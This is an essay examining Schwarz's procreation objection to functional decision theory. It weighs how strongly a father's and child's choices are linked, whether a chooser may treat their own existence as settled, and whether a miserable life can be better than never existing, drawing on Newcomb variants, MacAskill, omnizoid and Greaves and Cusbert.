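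The objection that evolution contains no computation like yours doesn't hold if your ancestors reasoned as you do. The commenter who raised it in 2011 added that you could be in a Newcomb-like situation with your parents if they made a similar decision when they had you. That case is almost the procreation problem, except that it doesn't assume having children would make you miserable.

### Parents who guess and parents who reason

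A comment under *You're in Newcomb's Box*, apparently by HonoreDB, suggests that some parents were justifiably confident about how their child would turn out and would not have had the child if they had expected something different. In a few families, the expectation will have been repugnant. Even then, a child who wants to have existed would seem to have a reason to live up to that expectation.

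By FDT's standards, most such parents are like the predictor who goes by nationality. They expect their child to take over the farm because children in their village usually do, and they haven't thought about how this child would reason. Before conception they couldn't have, since they didn't know which child they would get. At most they could imagine how any sensible child of theirs would see the matter. That would give them a crude model, and the rule above limits the sacrifice it could justify. If letting your parents down would have lowered your chance of existing by 5 per cent, FDT would recommend giving up less than 5 per cent of your life's value to please them.

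In the procreation problem, the only link is that father and child follow the same theory. HonoreDB offered a version of Newcomb's problem that resembles this more closely than Prometheus does. Omega picks the past player who most reminds him of you and fills the box if that player took one box, without making any prediction. HonoreDB thought you should still take one box if the difference in payoffs is large enough to outweigh your uncertainty about how closely you match that player.

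In Newcomb's problem with the usual sums, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff if it raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points, so a past player who is only slightly like you might be enough. In the procreation problem, procreating is better only if refraining would cut the chooser's chance of existing by more than 90 per cent, so a father who is only roughly like the chooser won't be enough.

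LessWrong readers discussed another case, "Creating Bob the Jerk", in 2012. Omega has given you the means to create Bob, who will make your life worse. If Bob had existed and you hadn't, he would have created you, but only if you are the sort of person who would create him. Bob examines your algorithm, so his choice depends on it in the way FDT requires. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give the worlds where Bob came first.

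One commenter gave those worlds the same weight as the worlds where you came first, and concluded that you should create Bob if doing so lowers your daily utility by less than half. The rule gives the same answer, because refusing would rule out half of the worlds you might exist in. A second commenter thought Bob's worlds were far less likely, since any description of Bob must include a description of you. If you came first in a thousand worlds for every one of Bob's, you should create him only if doing so lowers your utility by less than about a thousandth. The second commenter also imagined an Anti-Bob, who creates you if you don't create Bob. If Bob counts as a possible creator, so does Anti-Bob, who gives you a reason not to create Bob.

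The table sorts the cases by what your existence, or in the lesion problem your health, varied with.

| Case | What it varied with | Does FDT find subjunctive dependence? | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus works out how you would reason | a model of your decision function | yes | taking one box |
| Prometheus looks for a gene | a trait that goes with the choice | no | taking both boxes |
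| Azathoth | whether your ancestors had children | no, unless they reasoned as you do | ignoring evolution |
| Smoking lesion | the lesion | no | smoking |
| Parents with expectations | their guess about any child of theirs | very little | small sacrifices at most |
| Bob the Jerk | what your function outputs | yes | creating Bob if he is likely enough and not too much of a jerk |
| Procreation | the father's own use of FDT | yes, if he computed the same function | having children if the link is strong enough |

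### Do father and child compute the same function?

In the terms of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the father's and child's choices are subjunctively dependent only if father and child implement the same function. Both follow FDT, so they seem to meet this condition.

Two calculators that both add don't necessarily depend on the same sum. Suppose one computes 6288 + 1048 and the other computes 6288 + 1049. Then suppose, impossibly, that the first sum were 7337 instead of 7336. The second might be 7338, if the rest of arithmetic changed along with the first sum, or still 7337, if it didn't. The description of the calculators doesn't determine which.

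In FDT's formula, the chooser sets the function's output for a single input, which consists of the chooser's own beliefs, diagram of what depends on what, and observation. The father had a different wife and income, and probably a different idea of how miserable he would be. The chooser has reason to believe that the father faced the exact same choice, but two people can face the same choice with different beliefs about it. On a strict reading, any difference in the input means that the chooser's decision does not determine the father's, so an FDT chooser should refrain from procreating. Schwarz reads the theory much more loosely. He writes of the box problem that if FDT recommended two-boxing, then "any FDT agent throughout history would two-box".

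An intermediate reading would treat the link as a matter of degree. Let *s* be the probability that the father's output changes along with the chooser's, and assume that if it doesn't, he has children anyway. If the chooser is certain that the father followed FDT, refraining reduces their chance of existing by a fraction *s*, so FDT recommends having children only if the link is very strong, with *s* above 0.9. If the chooser is only 95 per cent sure that the father followed FDT, and other kinds of father have this child with probability 0.5, as before, *s* has to be above about 0.92.

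One commenter under HonoreDB's post, discussing the updateless theory from which FDT descends, guessed that logical correlations between ordinary humans are "probably pretty low", including for voting and having children. The commenter said this was an intuition and didn't know how to do the calculation. Someone replied that ordinary correlations between people seem pretty high, but wasn't sure that these were enough.

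A third commenter argued that you might have some control over your ancestors' choices if you act on considerations simple enough for them to have acted on too, but not if you act on sophisticated ones that never occurred to them. This is awkward for FDT, because the thought that is supposed to link the chooser to the father is "If FDT recommended refraining, I would probably not exist," which would occur only to specialists. Any father could have thought "Children would make me miserable, so no," but that isn't the thought FDT relies on for the link.

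### Supposing something impossible

Even if father and child compute the same function, the chooser still has to work out what would have happened if it had given a different output. Schwarz has three worries about this.

The first is that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, as in a proof by contradiction. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing would imply that the second box is both empty and full, along with every other claim.

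His second worry is that supposing FDT recommends something it doesn't would make the chooser's probabilities incoherent. When the chooser supposes that FDT recommends refraining, they presumably stay certain of elementary arithmetic. But if FDT in fact recommends procreating, some of these elementary truths entail that it doesn't recommend refraining. The chooser is then certain of some claims and also certain that a consequence of those claims is false, which the laws of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt a theorem by James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from conditions on an agent's preferences. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when the agent supposes something.

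The third worry bears most directly on Procreation. Philosophers understand fairly well what it is to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time. But a claim about what FDT outputs isn't about any particular time or place, and Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing such general claims, even when they could be true. The chooser is meant to think only about the father. But if FDT had recommended refraining to everyone who faced this choice, the mother's father might also have refrained, as might the fathers of the friends who introduced the couple, and then none of them would have been born. The chooser needs the probability of being born given all the changes to family history that the supposition brings, and the extent of those changes is unknown.

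MacAskill thinks the natural way to imagine such a world makes matters worse. Because the laws of nature rest on mathematics, if he imagines the nearest world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he gets one with no atoms or electrons and nothing of value. If the chooser did the same, the option FDT doesn't recommend would look worthless, and the chooser couldn't know which option that was before finishing the calculation.

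Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT agents have to imagine impossible things too, because they consider what would happen if their act changed while their decision function stayed the same. Schwarz answers that nobody defines CDT like that. When he imagines taking one box, he imagines that his decision function outputs one-boxing, which is possible. He adds that the versions of CDT by David Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms never use impossible propositions to evaluate ordinary options.

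Readers of omnizoid's 2026 post also raised problems for accounts of causal dependence. Lewis works out what would have happened if you had acted differently by looking at the closest possible world where you did, and one reader asked whether there is a fact about which world is closest. Another said that Pearl's definition of causation is ultimately circular. These are fair points, but you can at least test a causal diagram by changing something and seeing what else changes. Nobody can change what a function outputs and then check whether the fathers have changed.

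### A calculator with its signs reversed

MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when ours would not. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the calculator works out the sum and gives the negative of the answer, which is a different algorithm from ours. If a minus sign in front of an answer there means that the number is positive, the calculator runs our algorithm and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes, and that how you interpret their displays determines which algorithm each one runs.

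If he is right, FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem depends on how you choose to interpret the predictor's simulation. He also objects that most theories of computation let one process run very many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as your decision function. Supposing that the function had a different output would then mean supposing a different economy too, and the economy's effects on the value of the world would affect your decision about the boxes.

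Heighn answers that the two calculators run different algorithms, whatever the foreigners mean by a minus sign, but that both contain a sub-algorithm that works out the correct sum. The foreign calculator then adds or removes a minus sign. Both outputs therefore depend on the same function, which is all FDT requires. A reader of omnizoid's post reached the same result by arguing instead that the calculators run one algorithm with different labels. The reader recommended David Chalmers's account of computation, on which, roughly, a system runs a program if its parts interact in the pattern the program specifies, including for inputs it never receives.

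Heighn's answer deals with the calculators and shows that two systems can depend on the same function without doing the same thing. For example, a contrary father might work out what FDT recommends and do the opposite. An FDT chooser with such a father would refrain from procreating, because if FDT recommended procreating, the father would have had no children. FDT would therefore give the opposite advice to the one it gives in Schwarz's story, even though the father's choice would depend on FDT just as strongly.

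Neither answer helps much with an ordinary father. You can turn one calculator's display into the other's by flipping a sign, but no such rule turns a man's thoughts about fatherhood into his son's. On Chalmers's account, whether two brains run the same program depends on how finely you describe their parts. In a detailed description, no two brains do, so the father's decision is independent of the chooser's. If you describe each brain only as "weighs up the options by FDT and acts on the result", the two run the same program. The chooser's happiness therefore depends on which level of description somebody picks.

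### The argument that FDT gives no verdicts

Omnizoid turns these doubts into a general argument in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Every FDT recommendation depends on what other algorithms would do if yours gave a different output. Your brother's algorithm is somewhat like yours, and a near-perfect copy's is very like it, but Omnizoid thinks there is no fact about whether either would change along with yours. He concludes that FDT almost never recommends anything. In a footnote to the version on his own site, he makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs always match. This would cover a story in which father and child can't choose differently, but Schwarz intended a looser link.

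The obvious way to supply the missing fact is to use ordinary probabilities and ask how likely it is that your father's algorithm output "refrain", given that yours does. Omnizoid objects that this turns FDT into updateless EDT. FDT would then treat the lesion as a reason not to smoke, because learning that your algorithm outputs "smoke" makes it more likely that you have the lesion.

A defender of FDT might count only the probabilities of what other algorithms output, which would exclude the lesion because it isn't an algorithm. Omnizoid then changes the story so that the lesion itself is harmless, but an algorithm checks whether you have it and, if you do, damages your health and makes you likelier to smoke. Abstaining is now evidence that the algorithm hasn't harmed you, so the amended theory recommends abstaining, though the reason is no better than before. FDT therefore needs a measure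 of how alike two algorithms are that isn't just how often their outputs agree and that leaves out irrelevant likenesses, such as telling similar jokes. Omnizoid can't see what such a measure could be.

Omnizoid's next argument compares two predictors in a case where a gene goes with two-boxing 99.9 per cent of the time. One predictor checks for the gene, and the other simulates you and is wrong in exactly the same cases. Each puts $3,000 in the first box if she expects you to take only that box. The second box contains $1,000. Because the predictors always agree, omnizoid thinks your choice shouldn't depend on which of them filled the box. Yet FDT seems to recommend two-boxing if the predictor checked for the gene and one-boxing if she simulated you.

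A reader replied that FDT recommends two-boxing with both predictors. If the simulation always agrees with the gene, its result never varies with what FDT recommends, so the FDT agent has no influence over it. The reply works, but it shows how unusual the second predictor is, since a simulation that can only match the gene is hardly a simulation of someone's reasoning. In 2011, a commenter under HonoreDB's post made a similar comparison between a predictor who is right about you 95 per cent of the time and one who goes by a person who agrees with you 95 per cent of the time. Both make one-boxing worth $950,000. EDT treats the two alike, but FDT's recommendation depends on why the other person agrees with you.

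Omnizoid also describes a person who is psychologically identical to you until a prisoner's dilemma begins, and who then defects. Under FDT, you should defect too. But if you defect, the two of you run the same algorithm and you should cooperate, which would mean that you run different algorithms and should defect. In the procreation problem, the same reasoning produces no such loop, but it doesn't settle the choice either. The chooser knows that the father decided to have children. If the chooser does too, the two may well compute the same function, and there is a reason under FDT to approve. If the chooser refrains on the same input, they compute different functions, or one of them made a mistake. If the functions differ, the father's decision didn't depend on the chooser's, and refraining was fine.

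The most constructive reply to omnizoid came from a LessWrong reader who proposed testing for dependence by assuming that your algorithm gives a certain output in your situation and seeing what you can prove from that. In the reader's example, you are in a red room, playing a prisoner's dilemma against a twin in a blue room. You are a program written in C, and your twin is written in a version of C in which capital and small letters have swapped roles. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the reasoning leaves it valid, and translating between the languages never changes what a program does. So if you assume that you cooperate, you can prove that your twin does too. As omnizoid had asked, the test doesn't rely on how often the two of you agree.

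Suppose that the father's situation was the same as the chooser's except for names and dates. Then the chooser can use the same proof, and omnizoid is wrong to say that FDT gives no verdict. But if the situations differ in any other way, the chooser can't simply reuse the proof. If the father valued a life with children at 150,000 instead of 100,000, for example, his calculation used different numbers, and the chooser would have to show that the difference couldn't have affected the result. Sometimes they could, since both sums might be far from the threshold. But a real father is also influenced by things like his moods and his relatives, so the chooser has no exact calculation on which to base a proof.

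### If there is no fact about the father

If omnizoid is right and nothing settles whether the father's decision would have changed along with the chooser's, FDT gives no verdict in the procreation problem. Schwarz then can't use the case to show that FDT gives a bad verdict, and his conclusion, "So FDT says I should procreate", is too strong given his own worries about counterpossibles.

This would be a poor defence of FDT, because the same gap would leave it with no verdict about an imperfect twin or most Newcomb predictors, the cases its defenders use to recommend it. A theory that can't be refuted because it doesn't yet apply to anything is incomplete, as Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede when they call the missing account an open problem. Omnizoid, who thinks both that FDT has no content and that its advice is absurd, can combine the two complaints into a dilemma: if the link to the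 father is real, FDT gives bad advice, and if it isn't, FDT has no account of the links it relies on elsewhere.

A defender could avoid both by setting a strict standard that counts only the same function on exactly the same input. FDT agents would still cooperate with a perfect twin, and FDT would imply that nearly every real chooser should refrain. But the standard would also exclude other cases that FDT is meant to handle. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents form successful voting coalitions in elections, yet two voters are usually less alike than a father and son who both dread children. Their predictor also fails the standard, because she has an accurate mental picture of the agent's function but doesn't, strictly speaking, compute it.

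Treating dependence as a matter of degree works better. A weak link can justify one-boxing, where there is $1,000 to lose and $1,000,000 to gain, and perhaps voting, where the link may extend to thousands of people. The same link would be much too weak to justify giving up nine-tenths of the value of your life because of its connection to your father's choice. On this view, most people with FDT fathers should not procreate, and only a chooser who matches the father almost perfectly gets the advice to procreate that Schwarz objects to. One reader of MacAskill's essay granted that nobody has a precise concept of logical similarity yet, but said he would be shocked if the intuitive concept turned out not to matter. To distinguish a father who matches from one who doesn't quite, however, FDT would need a number for *s*, and nobody yet knows how to calculate one.

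## Whether a chooser may treat their own existence as settled

Suppose the link to the father is as strong as the argument for procreating needs. Then if the chooser's decision function had output "refrain", the father's would have too, and the chooser would never have been born. The two sides' second disagreement is about whether the chooser, who knows they are alive, may reason from that fact.

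If the chooser may treat their existence as settled, they should not procreate, however strong the link between their decision and their father's, because a living person is better off without the misery. That answer is enough for FDT's critics, but the opposite answer is not enough for its defenders. A CDT chooser who does not treat their existence as settled still refrains, since CDT holds the father's decision fixed. To show that the chooser should procreate, defenders also need the link.

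### Choosing by what you know

The critics hold that when you know how things stand, you should choose what is best given that knowledge. MacAskill calls his version of this principle Guaranteed Payoffs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he adds that people who are certain of their payoffs don't need expected utility theory, and that any plausible decision theory must respect the principle.

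You might object that nobody is ever quite certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill answers that you are certain of whatever counts as your evidence, and that similar principles would cover people who are nearly certain. These answers are hardly needed in the procreation problem, because it is hard to see how the chooser could be mistaken about existing. Someone who reads a note about a bomb, by contrast, can wonder whether the note is a hoax.

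Soares denies that FDT breaks the principle. He thinks the parties already disagree, before applying it, about which combinations of act and circumstance are possible. A CDT agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against her exact twin thinks that defecting guarantees her an extra $1,000, because she imagines the twin making the same choice whether she cooperates or defects. Soares says she should not consider "I defect and my twin cooperates", since it can't happen. Similarly, if the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is accurate, nobody reaches the city and then fails to pay, so a hitchhiker who imagines not paying should imagine dying in the desert. By the same reasoning, the chooser in the procreation problem would compare a miserable life with no life, and would not treat a happy childless life as possible.

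To save the principle this way, the chooser has to hold that the life they are living would never have begun if they refrained. Soares accepts that it is fair to call this sort of claim crazy, or simply false, and objects only to the charge that FDT turns down guaranteed payoffs. His objection is convincing in the twin case, where the agent doesn't know what the twin will do, but less convincing here, because the chooser knows what the father did.

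### Rating options before looking

FDT has a good reason to set observations aside when the boxes are transparent. To decide whether to fill box B, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do on seeing it full, even if the agent never sees it full. The agent's response to a full box therefore affects her winnings even when the box is empty. If she rates that response only by what happens when she is looking at a million dollars, she ignores the cases where it loses her the million.

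People can find this natural without having heard of FDT. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were followers of EDT. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely the million will be there, and many agreed, after some discussion, that this also applies when the boxes are transparent.

The father, however, only worked out what he himself should do. The chooser's response to being alive is connected to their birth only because the father computed the same function for his own case. So the reason for ignoring the fact that a box is full, which is that somebody considered in advance how you would respond to seeing it full, doesn't apply here.

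The commenter D also worried about how FDT treats observations. In November 2022, D asked Schwarz to imagine an aircraft with three identical autopilots and a circuit that follows the majority. D thought an FDT autopilot considering a new command would have to suppose that all three had given that command at every similar moment so far. This supposition would contradict the instruments, and D expected the plane to crash. Schwarz didn't see why it would, since we can ask what would follow from something we know to be false. But he thought it crazy to rate a command by its results in a situation the autopilot is sure it isn't in.

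A defender can partly answer this by noting that the instruments give different readings from moment to moment, so supposing a new output for the present readings needn't change the outputs for earlier ones. But a chooser who gives this answer can't also use the argument for procreating, which requires the father's situation to count as the same input as the chooser's own.

Anyone who rates options from a standpoint before an observation also has to say which standpoint to use. In the case of the boxes, it is the agent's own standpoint just before looking. People sympathetic to updateless theories have pointed out that in other cases nobody may ever have occupied the required standpoint. In the procreation problem, the chooser has to set aside the knowledge that they exist while still knowing that children would make them miserable and that their father followed FDT, and they never knew those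 things without also knowing that they existed.

A defender can reply that this is only a way of calculating, and that nobody needs to have occupied the position. But the usual arguments for calculating this way rely on a real earlier time. We can ask what the hitchhiker would have wanted to commit to in the desert, and an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before seeing the boxes. The chooser had no earlier time in which to make commitments, and nobody can pay to avoid learning that they exist.

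### Could you be merely hypothetical?

In January 2019 dxu tried to show that you can't take your own situation for granted, even while you are in it. The argument starts from the fact that an outcome can depend on something that never happens. Suppose a superintelligent being gives you $500 if it predicts that you would beat Kasparov at chess. You never play the game, but your money depends on how it would have gone. We could also tell the story from the point of view of the player in the predicted game, who finds Kasparov across the board and doesn't know that they are hypothetical.

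According to dxu, we can retell Blackmail in the same way. The person who has just received the threat might be the real you or a hypothetical version of you, and your decision determines which. If you pay, you are almost certainly real, but if you refuse, you are very likely hypothetical and the real you was never blackmailed, so you should refuse.

The argument looks worse when applied to the procreation problem. In Blackmail, you can be glad to be hypothetical because a real you is better off, but in the procreation problem, a hypothetical chooser has no real counterpart to benefit. Another reader's amended version of dxu's claim fits this case better. The reader said that you know who you are but not whether you ever existed, and that your decision determines whether you did.

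In May 2020, a commenter relayed dxu's argument to Schwarz, who replied, "I am sure that I am the real version of myself". He was also sure that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he understood what dxu meant but found no argument that it mattered to rational choice.

Schwarz is right that anyone wondering whether they exist can be sure they do, because hypothetical people don't wonder about anything. But a decision function still has an output for the input "alive" even if nobody is alive to supply that input. This would matter if someone had consulted that output before deciding whether to create the chooser. Prometheus might have done so using his blueprints, but the father in the procreation problem didn't.

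### The procedure and the person

Soares puts the point less paradoxically. He thinks his decision procedure controls the future of each place where something runs it, not that he, the whole person with his memories and moods, can control the past. The procedure is much smaller than the person, so it can be run in many more places. For example, a predictor might be able to follow your reasoning about two boxes without knowing what picture you would draw on a whiteboard.

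The procreation problem requires no backward causation. The father ran the decision procedure before the chooser was born, and the chooser runs it again before becoming happy or miserable. The birth and the chooser's happiness or misery both depend on the same output of that procedure, so FDT considers them together.

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares wrote with Levinstein, gives the person a larger role. It argues that you control your algorithm, and therefore your twin's, because the two are the same. In his later remarks, Soares says that neither twin controls the other and that the shared procedure governs both. This later view is more plausible, but it leaves open what the chooser should do now. The procedure may well have produced the chooser's birth, but only the misery is still to come.

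Soares would answer that you can't step outside your own procedure, and that if you think you can, you have misidentified the part of you that makes decisions. This is true but doesn't help much, because the dispute is over which procedure a person ought to have. A chooser who refrains from procreating might be following a different one.

If you identify yourself with the procedure and care about how things go wherever it runs, you also, awkwardly, have to count the father's life as well as the chooser's. On Heighn's figures, and ignoring accidents, father and child together get 200,000 if the procedure outputs "procreate", while the father alone gets 1,000,000 if it outputs "refrain". Procreating gives the higher total only in a family with more than ten generations of FDT followers. FDT recommends procreating to a single child because it uses the child's own utilities, and the child values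 only their own life.

### Which fact to hold fixed

Soares also defends the view with his idea that decisions work by making bad outcomes inconsistent. In his example, you are told that you may have a cookie or a bonk on the head, and that you are going to choose the bonk. If you choose the cookie, that description was false, so you can't assume that you would get a cookie. You need to know what happens to people who make the description false. In Parfit's hitchhiker they die in the desert, so you should pay, and in the procreation problem they were never born.

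Since real predictors make mistakes, Soares splits each problem into a case where the prediction was sound and a case where it had nothing to do with the agent. The main theories all agree on how to combine the cases and about the second case, and disagree only about the first. In the procreation problem, the father's decision either varies with the chooser's or doesn't. If it doesn't, the chooser should refrain from having children. If it does, refraining contradicts the chooser's being alive. CDT has the chooser imagine being alive and childless anyway, while Soares would have them imagine never having been born.

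The chooser doesn't control how their father reasoned, so they can't justify refraining by saying, "I'm alive, so if I refrain, that will show that my father's decision didn't vary with mine, and then refraining was right." Soares makes the same objection to the matching argument about the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, which wrongly treats the driver's accuracy as something you control.

But the chooser doesn't control having been born, and Soares lets that vary. Refraining is inconsistent with the birth and the match between father and child taken together, so a chooser who imagines refraining has to give up one of them. The inconsistency alone doesn't determine which. A defender gives up the birth because it came after the father's reasoning and resulted from it. A critic gives up the match, and has the advantage that the chooser is certain of the birth but has only some evidence of the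 match.

### "You already exist"

Heighn says that FDT beats CDT in Procreation*, where the father follows whatever theory the chooser follows. One reader objected that you, the chooser, already exist, though you could be unsure how many branches you exist in, meaning how many of the ways things might have gone include you. To say that FDT does better, the reader argued, Heighn would have to argue that you should care about this number, which is arguably a matter of preference.

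Heighn granted that he exists and inferred that, because he makes the same decision as his father, he will procreate and isn't a follower of CDT. On this view the question "Should I procreate?" is misleading. If we leave open whether he exists, it isn't clear who is asking, and if we assume that he does, he is bound to procreate and has little left to decide.

This holds only if father and child can't differ in whether they have children. By Heighn's own figures, a few CDT choosers are born by accident and can enjoy a childless life. They know that they exist, and they still have a decision to make. Schwarz's story requires only that such exceptions be possible.

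The chooser's preferences matter here. One chooser might care only about how their life goes from now on, while another also wants it to have been likely that they would be born. When Schwarz's chooser says that they highly value existing, they could mean either. The first chooser already has what they want and loses nothing by not procreating. The second has some reason to procreate, but only if not procreating goes with a lower chance of having been born, which a causal decision theorist will deny. So knowing what the chooser cares about isn't enough to settle the dispute.

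### The bomb and the sleepers

Two cases that don't involve a father test how far each side will take its principle. In Bomb, MacAskill removes every ordinary reason for taking the left box. The predictor is long dead and has left a note saying that she put a bomb in the left box. You are the last person in the universe, with a happy life ahead of you. Nobody will ever predict your acts again, so you can't be protecting your reputation or deterring anyone.

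Under FDT, you set the note aside and compare your function's two possible outputs. If it outputs "Left", you have a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. If it outputs "Right", you lose $100. So FDT recommends Left unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But once you take the note into account, you are choosing between burning to death for certain and paying $100. MacAskill finds FDT's recommendation much more implausible than the worst recommendation of CDT or EDT.

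FDT's recommendation depends on what the predictor showed her simulation of you, which MacAskill doesn't specify. One reader suggested taking Left unless you see evidence of a bomb. If you follow this rule and she simulated you reading the note, the simulation chooses Right and you find a bomb. If she simulated you looking at a harmless box, the simulation chooses Left and you find no bomb. In the second case, her prediction didn't depend on how you respond to the note, so FDT recommends Right if you read it. FDT recommends Left, as MacAskill claims, only if the simulation saw what you see.

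On that assumption, dxu's argument becomes reasonable, because there is another version of you. Suppose the simulation is conscious and can't tell that it is a simulation. If you are someone who takes Left, the simulation always reads the note, while the real you reads it once in a trillion trillion times. So when you find yourself reading it, you are almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left saves the real you $100. Even a CDT agent could reason this way if she cared about the person being simulated and already expected to take Left.

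Omnizoid rejects the argument that he might be the simulation. He stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so he knows he isn't it, and adds that a selfish simulation wouldn't care what happened to him. A reader replied that if you can tell the difference, and it affects your choice, the simulation is a poor guide to what you will do. The reader also doubted that it makes sense to be selfish about one particular copy. Either way, the argument doesn't apply to the chooser in the procreation problem, because no one simulated them.

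Omnizoid's 2026 case of the sleepers falls between Bomb and Procreation. A predictor wakes the sleepers only if she expects them to cut off a leg thirty years later. Let *W* be the value of a waking life with both legs and *L* the loss from cutting one off, and count sleeping on as zero. Since the predictor is right 99.9 per cent of the time, cutting is worth 0.999(*W* − *L*) and keeping the leg is worth 0.001*W*. FDT therefore recommends cutting if *L* is less than about 99.9 per cent of *W*, so it would also recommend sacrifices much greater than a leg.

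FDT doesn't take into account how long you have been awake, so the thirty years don't change its calculation, but they make its advice harder to accept. Omnizoid says that your chance of being awake is already 100 per cent, so using the saw can't raise it.

Unlike the chooser, the sleepers were alive before the prediction, so they could have tried to bind themselves to cut off the leg if they had known what was coming. Schwarz has some sympathy with the view of Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne that ideally rational agents could bind themselves in this way. He thinks a sleeper who had done so would only be carrying out a plan by cutting off the leg, and that a sleeper with no such plan should keep it.

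The table compares three ways of choosing. The middle one is to do what someone with the most useful disposition would do, where a disposition's usefulness depends only on what it causes.

| Case | What you know | Did anyone work out your response beforehand? | Choosing by what you know | Choosing by the best disposition | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes | box B is full | yes | take both | take only B | take only B |
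| Bomb | the bomb is in Left | yes | take Right | take Left | take Left |
| Sleepers | you are awake | yes | keep the leg | cut it off | cut it off |
| Procreation | you are alive | no | refrain | refrain | procreate, if the link is strong enough |

Someone can take the left box, or cut off the leg, and still refrain from having children without contradicting themselves, depending on why they accept FDT's advice in the first two cases. They may accept it because the predictor examined them, so that being a Left-taker usually keeps the bomb away. That reason doesn't apply to a father who examined nobody. But someone who reasons this way is no longer following FDT, and has to defect against a twin whose choice their disposition can't affect, which many people drawn to FDT would hate to do.

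Followers of FDT can also refrain if they think the father's reasoning was too unlike their own. But if they accept both the strong link and FDT's way of treating observations, they can't refrain, because those two premises make up the argument for procreating.

One compromise is to set aside every observation except that you exist. Someone who did this would cut off a leg to have been woken but not to have been created. This difference looks arbitrary if the two predictors use the same method and the lives are equally good. The best defence is that the sleeper already existed and had a stake in the prediction, so they could have wanted to be bound by it, whereas the chooser could not have wanted this before they were born.

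## Whether a miserable life can be better than never existing

Suppose the chooser accepts the strong link to the father and sets aside the fact of being alive. If refraining probably means never having existed, the chooser also has to put a value on that outcome to do FDT's calculation. Heighn sets this value at zero. CDT and EDT don't require it.

Schwarz's chooser values existing highly, even existing miserably, and Schwarz doesn't argue for this ranking. The commenter artifax, who thought the story inconsistent, also assumed that a miserable life is better than not existing. But people can mean different things by valuing existence, and not all of these meanings help FDT.

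### What valuing existence could mean

Most people who said they would rather be miserable than not exist would mean that they want to go on living. That preference concerns the future of someone already alive, so it has no bearing on the procreation problem, where nobody dies. Someone who chooses not to have children goes on living contentedly. HonoreDB makes this distinction in *You're in Newcomb's Box*, remarking that some people would hate to cease existing but "wouldn't mind ceasing to have ever existed". Such a person could badly want to stay alive and still see no reason to make sacrifices in order to have been born.

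The chooser might instead mean that their life is worth having, because the good in it outweighs the bad. They can judge this without any view on whether it would have mattered if their life had never begun. In *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Chad Vance argues that a life can be worth living and yet "not worth initiating", because every child runs a high risk of severe harm. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Johann Frick defends the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that won't be worth living, but no moral reason to create one just because it will be. Vance and Frick write about reasons for creating other people, but anyone who agrees with them could call their own life good without thinking it important that it ever started.

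Or the chooser might prefer a world that contains them to one that doesn't. HonoreDB "scores" the universe this way and suspects that most people do too. FDT requires this comparison because if the function output "refrain", the chooser would probably never have been born.

### Can existing be better for someone?

To get from the claim that a life is worth having to the comparison FDT needs, you might try saying that such a life is better *for the chooser* than never existing. Philosophers have disputed claims like this for decades, largely because of the nonidentity problem.

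The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that if your parents had waited a few months, or perhaps a split second, they would very probably have conceived somebody else instead of you. In Derek Parfit's best-known example, a community decides to use up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But the policy also changes when people conceive, so the people who suffer later would almost certainly never have existed if the community had conserved. If their lives are still worth having, it is hard to say whom the policy has harmed. On the view that "what is bad must be bad for someone", the community has done nothing wrong, which few people can believe.

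The chooser is in a similar position to these later people. The chooser's existence depends on a decision made before they were conceived, and a different decision would have given them no life rather than a better one. But the only question for Parfit's people is whether they can complain about that decision, while FDT recommends that the chooser have a child even though this will make them miserable.

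The best-known argument against the comparison comes from John Broome. If living were better for a woman than never having lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her. But in that case "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert take this argument apart in a paper in Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021). They find two premises in it:

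- If one world is better for a person than another, this would be true whichever of the two worlds were the real one.
- One world can be better for a person than another only if that person exists.

Together these premises imply that the person has to exist in both worlds. But Greaves and Cusbert think the second premise rules out too much. Imagine Connie, who doesn't exist but might have, and who would have been twice as well off in one possible world as in another. Both sides of the dispute want to say that the first world is better for her. The second premise rules this out because Connie doesn't exist. And if such comparisons can't vary from world to world, no world is better than any other for anyone who might not have existed, which is absurd. So one of the premises must be false.

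Some philosophers give up the first. They say that the actual world is better for you than one without you, but that it wouldn't have been better for you if you had never existed. This view suits the chooser quite well, since they exist and are making the comparison. It fits less well with FDT's updateless evaluation of options, which sets aside the chooser's existence but would rely on a comparison that holds only because they exist. A defender can answer that FDT uses the chooser's values as they are, even when it sets aside the observation that the chooser exists.

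Greaves and Cusbert give up the second premise. On their account, when we say that one world is better for Peggy than another, we are comparing two lives, meaning two ways things could go for her. They count never being born as one of these ways and call it a null life. Nobody can live a null life, but they see nothing incoherent in ranking it against other lives. The natural ranking puts it below every life with positive well-being and above every life with negative well-being. They claim only that neither metaphysics nor the meaning of "better for" rules this ranking out, not that it is correct.

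Even if they are right, the ranking may not help Schwarz. It places the chooser's life above never existing only if that life is good on balance, and "miserable" suggests that it isn't. On Heighn's scale, the life with children is worth 100,000 more than never existing, so it is well worth having. If it were worth −100,000, FDT would value procreating at −99,000 and refraining at 10,000, and it would recommend refraining no matter how closely father and child were linked.

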